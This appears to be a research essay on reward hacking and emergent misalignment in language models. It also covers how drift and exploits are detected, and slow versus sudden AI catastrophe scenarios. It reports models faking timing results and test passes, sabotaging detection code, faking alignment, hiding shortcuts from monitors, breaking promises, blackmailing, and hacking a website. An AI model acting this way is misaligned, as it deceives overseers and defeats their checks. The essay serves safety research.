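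Style matters even less if the reward depends on a correct final answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning. These were new problems marked by nearly the same standard as the reward, so most of the reward gain was probably real. The model's written reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages, which the reward didn't penalise.

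There is also evidence of broad gains outside mathematics. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The trained model did better than a baseline that used the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. This count doesn't show the size of the gains or any reward shares. A single cause, such as greater caution, could also raise many of these scores at once.

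Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own synthetic data. They succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The model improved on alignment benchmarks and in fields absent from training, and it became harder to corrupt with a hostile persona. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

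A broad gain in behaviour can come from a very narrow change in a model's weights. Training adds a matrix of changes to each weight matrix. Any such matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest piece alone recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. That figure is the share of the gain from one piece of the weight change, not from one behaviour. One piece can influence every output, so concentration in the weights is no sign of an exploit.

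### A few features in most outputs

In *A Long Way to Go*, one of the few studies to measure reward share directly, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. When they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, the reward rose much less than it did overall, so most of the gain came from the shift to longer outputs. They then trained models with a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved over the starting model. However, a language model judged this improvement, and such judges may also give longer answers higher ratings.

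These were small models by today's standards, but similar problems have since reached ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

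OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A feature that makes most answers a little more pleasing can easily pass such tests. The account doesn't report how often the model flattered users or what share of the reward came from flattery. It mainly discusses severity, such as the effect on users' mental health.

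*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied how length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness each affect preference models. In pairs of answers made to differ mainly in one of these features, the models chose the answer with more of it over 60% of the time. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preference labels (-0.12) but positively with the labels of a strong reward model (+0.36).

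People's preferences can also depend on a few features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into features, most of them inactive at any one time. In seven preference datasets, a small number of interpretable features provided most of the predictive power of a black-box model. Whether a feature was desirable sometimes depended on the dataset. Reddit users liked jokes, for example, but raters in two other datasets disliked them.

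Both studies measure what reward models or raters respond to, but not how much each feature contributes to the gain from training. As with the Gaussian components, a feature with a large weight contributes little if it hardly varies.

A feature's growing frequency doesn't prove that it raised the reward, since traits that merely accompany a high reward spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks such traits in a model's internal activations as well as its outputs. If thorough answers score higher and also tend to contain bullet points, training may make bullet points more common even if they add nothing to the score. Counting them would show how common they are, but not how much they contribute to the reward.

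### Exploits and how often they occur

The clearest rates of exploitation in frontier models come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and instead altered the timing code so that it always reported a fast result.

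METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on its opportunity to cheat, so no single rate describes it. These frequencies come from evaluations, and they don't show how much of o3's reward during training came from exploits.

When rewards are pass-or-fail, an exploit can add at most 1 to the reward of any output, so it can account for much of the gain only if it becomes common. Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks, and an exploit takes five of them from never passing to always passing. This adds 0.05 to the average reward. If real improvement on the other tasks adds 0.20, the exploit accounts for 20% of the total gain, but all of the gain on those five tasks. Pass-or-fail rewards rule out the rare output with an enormous reward that the theorems about heavy tails depend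 on, but the gain can still be concentrated in a few tasks.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring severity in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic's study of its own training environments. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early with the code that signals success, and other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to be aligned.

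Since the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, the study doesn't estimate how often ordinary training leads to cheating. The 12% and the 50% are how often models that had learned to cheat did something more serious. These frequencies also depend on how training presents the exploit. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model continued to cheat. Two models that cheat equally often, and presumably have much the same reward share, can therefore differ greatly in how serious their misbehaviour is.

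Measured frequencies can also fall because exploits become harder to see. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but unmentioned ones rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have shown a large improvement. These figures measure how often the model took shortcuts and admitted them, not how much reward the shortcuts earned or how much damage they did.

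Penalising the exploits that a monitor detects carries a similar risk, because the remaining exploits are the ones it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to avoid this by letting the model learn from detected exploits only in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this method also prevented exploits that the monitors couldn't detect. This suggests the detected and undetected exploits depended partly on the same learned parameters, so a collection of narrow exploits can have a common cause.

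### What the model believes about its grader

One possible common cause is that the model tries to work out what its grader will score highly, where the grader is something like a reward model or a set of automatic tests. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A simulated boat that circles to collect points instead of finishing its race is hacking the reward, although it has no concept of a reward. A language model that considers faking a test result, but does the task properly because it expects the grader to detect the fake, is seeking reward without hacking it. Exploits could therefore become rarer during training while reward-seeking becomes more common.

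A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite, while the other copy learns the reverse. They then measure how much more often the behaviour occurs in the copy that thinks the grader prefers it, a difference they call the grader gap.

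If the first copy uses a certain coding style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. Because the grader and the users are given opposing preferences, both copies read about both styles, which rules out the simpler explanation that the documents merely bring the style to the model's attention.

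The researchers applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

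| What the documents taught the model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In the late model, belief in a grader that rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. The other belief left the rate close to its level before the documents. The early model broke the promise much less often after either set of documents, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty. The test measures how strongly the frequency of a behaviour depends on a belief. It does not measure reward share, and the behaviour is only as severe as a broken promise in a test.

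On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough to find every case.

Training a model to exploit tests can make it more sensitive to graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, includes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on a question of coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The training had a weaker effect on how much the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, cheated, and its grader gap changed far less.

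It is uncertain how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the independent researcher vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ, but the Olmo 3 result counts against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently.

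Meinke's main concern is severity. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score in a new situation. If he is right, a list of the exploits rewarded in training would not have included the most harmful one.

### What varied training favours

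Developers often respond to an exploit by adding tasks on which it fails. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training makes strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, more common.

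A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each training step in an environment takes any behaviour that earns more reward there and multiplies its odds by 1.05. A local exploit, which works in only one environment, starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A general strategy of working out what the grader checks starts at 1 in a million. With only one environment, the exploit reaches even odds after about 142 steps, while the general strategy would need about 283.

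When ten environments share the steps equally, each local exploit improves in only a tenth of the steps and needs about 1,420 in total. The general strategy improves at every step, so it still needs 283. By then, each local exploit has risen to only about 0.4%, so the variety of environments has suppressed the exploits and left the general strategy without competitors.

In this calculation, the general strategy wins if there are more than two environments. If it started at 1 in a billion, it would need more than three, so the variety needed grows only like the logarithm of the strategy's initial rarity. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model and finds a boundary that is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so the variety needed grows like a power of the initial rarity, which is much faster. In both models, even a very rare general strategy wins if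 there is enough variety.

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. If a model has to learn separately how to satisfy a unit test and a medical rubric, its reward-seeking is a set of local strategies, and a variety of environments slows those down too. The assumption becomes more plausible as models get better at recognising that something is grading them.

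Like reward-seeking, doing the task as intended is a general strategy, and it usually starts out far more common. Varied training favours both over local exploits. It favours reward-seeking over the intended behaviour only where graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate, or where thinking about the grader helps the model find the right answer. When graders are accurate, the two strategies get the same reward, so the reward does not select against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training tasks would be enough to prevent it.

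A general strategy of this kind would be hard to recognise from the gains. It would raise scores in all the environments, just as a shared feature raises every component of a reward, so no task would stand out. A model that has learned to infer what graders reward could also pass the tests that give the best evidence of broad improvement. It may do well on 50 new benchmarks, because benchmarks have graders too. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues could thus reflect better values, a better sense of what evaluators reward, or both. Applying the contrastive-belief test to models trained this way would help distinguish these explanations.

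## Whether gradual drift is safer than a sharp exploit

Drift and exploits can each raise a proxy reward without improving a model's work. The tail theorems show how a high score arises but not how much harm follows, so they don't settle which is more dangerous. When Kwa and colleagues rewarded a model for using the word "the", its proxy reward passed one billion, but the texts were merely useless. A coding agent that skips a failing test might gain only one point but leave a dangerous fault in a hospital's software.

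### The two arguments

Gradual drift may seem safer because it changes each output only a little, so a typical answer is unlikely to do much damage. But even a small shift can make extreme outputs much more common. Suppose that some harmful quality of the outputs is standard Gaussian and does real damage only above 5. If drift raises the mean by 1, damaging outputs become about 110 times as common, because exceeding 5 is now as likely as exceeding 4 was before.

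Another argument that gradual drift is safer is that true quality may rise along with the proxy. It does so at the optimum under a KL penalty when the true value and the error are independent and have light enough tails. But it need not rise when the error depends on the true value. Flattery, for instance, can win approval by making answers less honest.

The argument that drift is safer also assumes that a slow change leaves time for correction. That time helps only if somebody measures the right quality against a fixed standard, and drift can move the standard too. If developers collect new ratings from people who have got used to flattering answers, or use a drifted model as the judge, the drifted answers will look normal.

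The opposite argument is that a sharp exploit is safer because it is easier to notice. Anyone who reads a program that exits early with a success code can see that it cheats, whereas no single flattering answer proves that a model has drifted. Once developers find the exploit, they can repair the faulty test or cap the reward. But a patch removes only the exploits they know about, and a penalty can make the others harder to see.

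An exploit might also leave the model's other behaviour intact, while drift affects nearly all of it. The single-big-jump principle seems to support this, because when one summand makes the sum large, the other n - 1 keep their ordinary distribution. But the principle applies to independent summands, and a model's behaviours all depend on the same parameters, so experiments are needed to test whether an exploit leaves other behaviour intact.

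### How many outputs a test needs

A tester who compares a new model with an old one needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

outputs from each to detect a shift of δ standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size.

If an exploit occurs with probability p per output, the probability that it appears in none of n outputs is (1 - p)ⁿ, or about exp(-pn). Since exp(-3) is about 0.05, about 3/p outputs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

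| Change | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 per model |
| Shift of 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 per model |
| Shift of 0.01 standard deviations | 157,000 per model |
| Exploit in 1 output in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Exploit in 1 output in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is therefore much easier to find than an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. Checking 20 qualities instead of one takes only about 12,000 outputs per model, even with a stricter significance level for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. But the tester must already know which qualities to measure, because a larger sample doesn't reveal a shift in a quality that nobody checks.

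Drift can also happen in steps that are hard to detect individually. Suppose each of ten updates shifts a quality by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction. Detecting one such step takes 157,000 outputs per model, but comparing the tenth version with the original takes only about 1,600. Keeping an old model as a fixed baseline therefore makes gradual drift easier to detect.

A tester must also recognise an exploit when it appears. If 300,000 outputs include three real exploits, and an automatic checker wrongly flags one ordinary output in 1,000, the tester will have to pick out those three from about 300 false alarms.

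Better sampling can reduce these numbers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which relies on the same change of measure as the lower bound in Cramér's theorem. The method steers a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, then reweights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

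Their brute-force results also show that a single answer is weak evidence of how a model will behave over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it chose the most probable token at each step. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, fit the upper tail of these probabilities and predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Both methods also require someone to specify the behaviour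 in advance, so they offer little protection against an exploit that nobody has imagined.

Deployment produces far more outputs than any test. At a billion outputs a day, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 occurs about 10,000 times a day, so it will appear almost at once, but the people who encounter it may be the ones it harms.

Deployment can reveal large drift quickly too. The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users partly because no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

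A more trivial drift lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

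During training, the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also had the habit. The goblins were harmless, but a harmful behaviour could spread in the same way, so an exploit that starts in one narrow setting can turn into drift across most outputs.

### Severity, shared failures and reversal

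Expected harm per day is the number of daily outputs times the probability of the behaviour times the harm of each occurrence. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs therefore does as much expected harm as a drift that affects every output only if each occurrence is 100,000 times as harmful. Deleting a database may well be that much worse than giving a slightly evasive answer, but formatting a report badly is not.

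Expected harm doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model run in different companies, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, 0.1 copies fail per day. If the failures are independent, two or more copies fail on only about one day in 200, and 100 copies practically never fail on the same day. If one event triggers the same flaw in every copy, all 10,000 fail together with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per day. The average is still 0.1, but when that happens there may be no working copies left to take over.

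Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they are likely to share their flaws. This makes exploits more dangerous than their frequency suggests. Drift also affects all copies, but it spreads the harm over many days instead of concentrating it in one.

Developers can withdraw a drifted model as easily as one with an exploit, by restoring an earlier version, but this doesn't undo what the model has already done. An exploit can cause irreversible harm in a single act, such as publishing stolen data, whereas the effects of drift usually build up over many outputs. Drift is therefore safer in this respect, unless people come to depend so heavily on the changed systems that they can no longer go back.

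### How far exploits spread

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic found in a study of its own training environments that learning to cheat could have this effect. Attempts to replicate this finding in open models have had mixed results.

The clearest replication is by Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. To measure wider misalignment, they combined an automated audit with two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Repairing the faulty environments before training prevented the rise,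 as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated attitude to an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how far the exploit's effects will spread.

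*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports weaker effects in models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their overall misalignment scores were mostly between 2% and 15%. In the run with the highest score, 14.8%, the model framed a colleague in 71% of trials but did badly on only a few of the other tests. In one setting, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

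In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in models that learned to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding environments without telling them about the exploits. The models still discovered many, including replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. They cheated more in unfamiliar environments too, but scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests. Midway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov told the model that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned system. It went on cheating and still showed no wider misalignment.

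Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they are capable of the wider effect. One possible explanation is that documents about cheating teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait and associate it with malice. But Jose and Stastny got the wider effect with hints alone, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software.

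Even without wider misalignment, learning one exploit can make a model more likely to use others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on some exploits made GPT-OSS models use other exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to cheat. Qwen models did so only when asked.

Experiments that induce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning, without any reward, also suggest that it is sensitive to details. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the format of the training prompts, which reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found large differences in susceptibility across eight open models and 13 datasets, but no clear relationship with model size. It warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge and the test questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

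Misalignment may be harder to reverse than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against a second round of harmful advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of harmful advice misaligned the model again.

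A repair can also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If such a trigger is rare, finding it is as hard as finding a rare exploit.

Developers therefore can't generally assume that an exploit leaves the rest of the model intact, although this held fairly well for Yudelson and Ivanov. After finding an exploit, developers need to test unrelated behaviour too.

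### Slow and sudden catastrophes

There is a similar disagreement in the debate about how AI might cause a catastrophe, though it concerns whole societies instead of one model's outputs. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow failure that ends "with a whimper" and a sudden one that ends "with a bang".

The slow failure begins because machine learning is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as less crime. For a while people notice the problems and improve the measures. Eventually this work becomes too complex for human reasoning, and the systems that pursue the measures resist large-scale fixes. People keep getting richer in the meantime, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

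In the sudden failure, training produces systems that seek influence. They perform well at first because doing so gains them influence. Once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the systems' incentives change. A war or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, with no opportunity to correct course. Christiano adds that a society that efficiently stops small failures, for example by patching exploits, may never get the warning that a medium-sized failure would give.

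Christiano doesn't say which failure is safer. He expects them to interact and sees no clear boundary between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing it. He also thinks slow change doesn't always leave time for correction. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that people will eventually be unable to take work back from AI systems, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, will oppose it.

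Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow catastrophe needs neither a sudden jump in capabilities nor AI systems that seek power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these systems depend on human work. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like a state funded by oil.

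Kulveit and colleagues then argue that the losses of influence reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Using one system to protect another may only move the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people depend more on the state just as their influence over it declines. Rapid growth could hide this, and they think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

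*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from an accumulative one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

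Her accumulative scenario includes both a slow build-up and a sudden event, so asking which is safer would miss how they work together. The theorems about independent summands also don't apply to it, because each harm makes the others more likely or more damaging.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. In his view, they describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He expects conflict over AI to change the course of events, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major disruption. If he is right, a slow decline would be easier to notice than these scenarios suggest, but it might not be peaceful.

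Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that competition will displace those who hold back and that AI-powered security forces could make protest ineffective. So they disagree with Jedlička largely about timing, since opposition works best while institutions still need the people who oppose them. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but the company still depended on its users.
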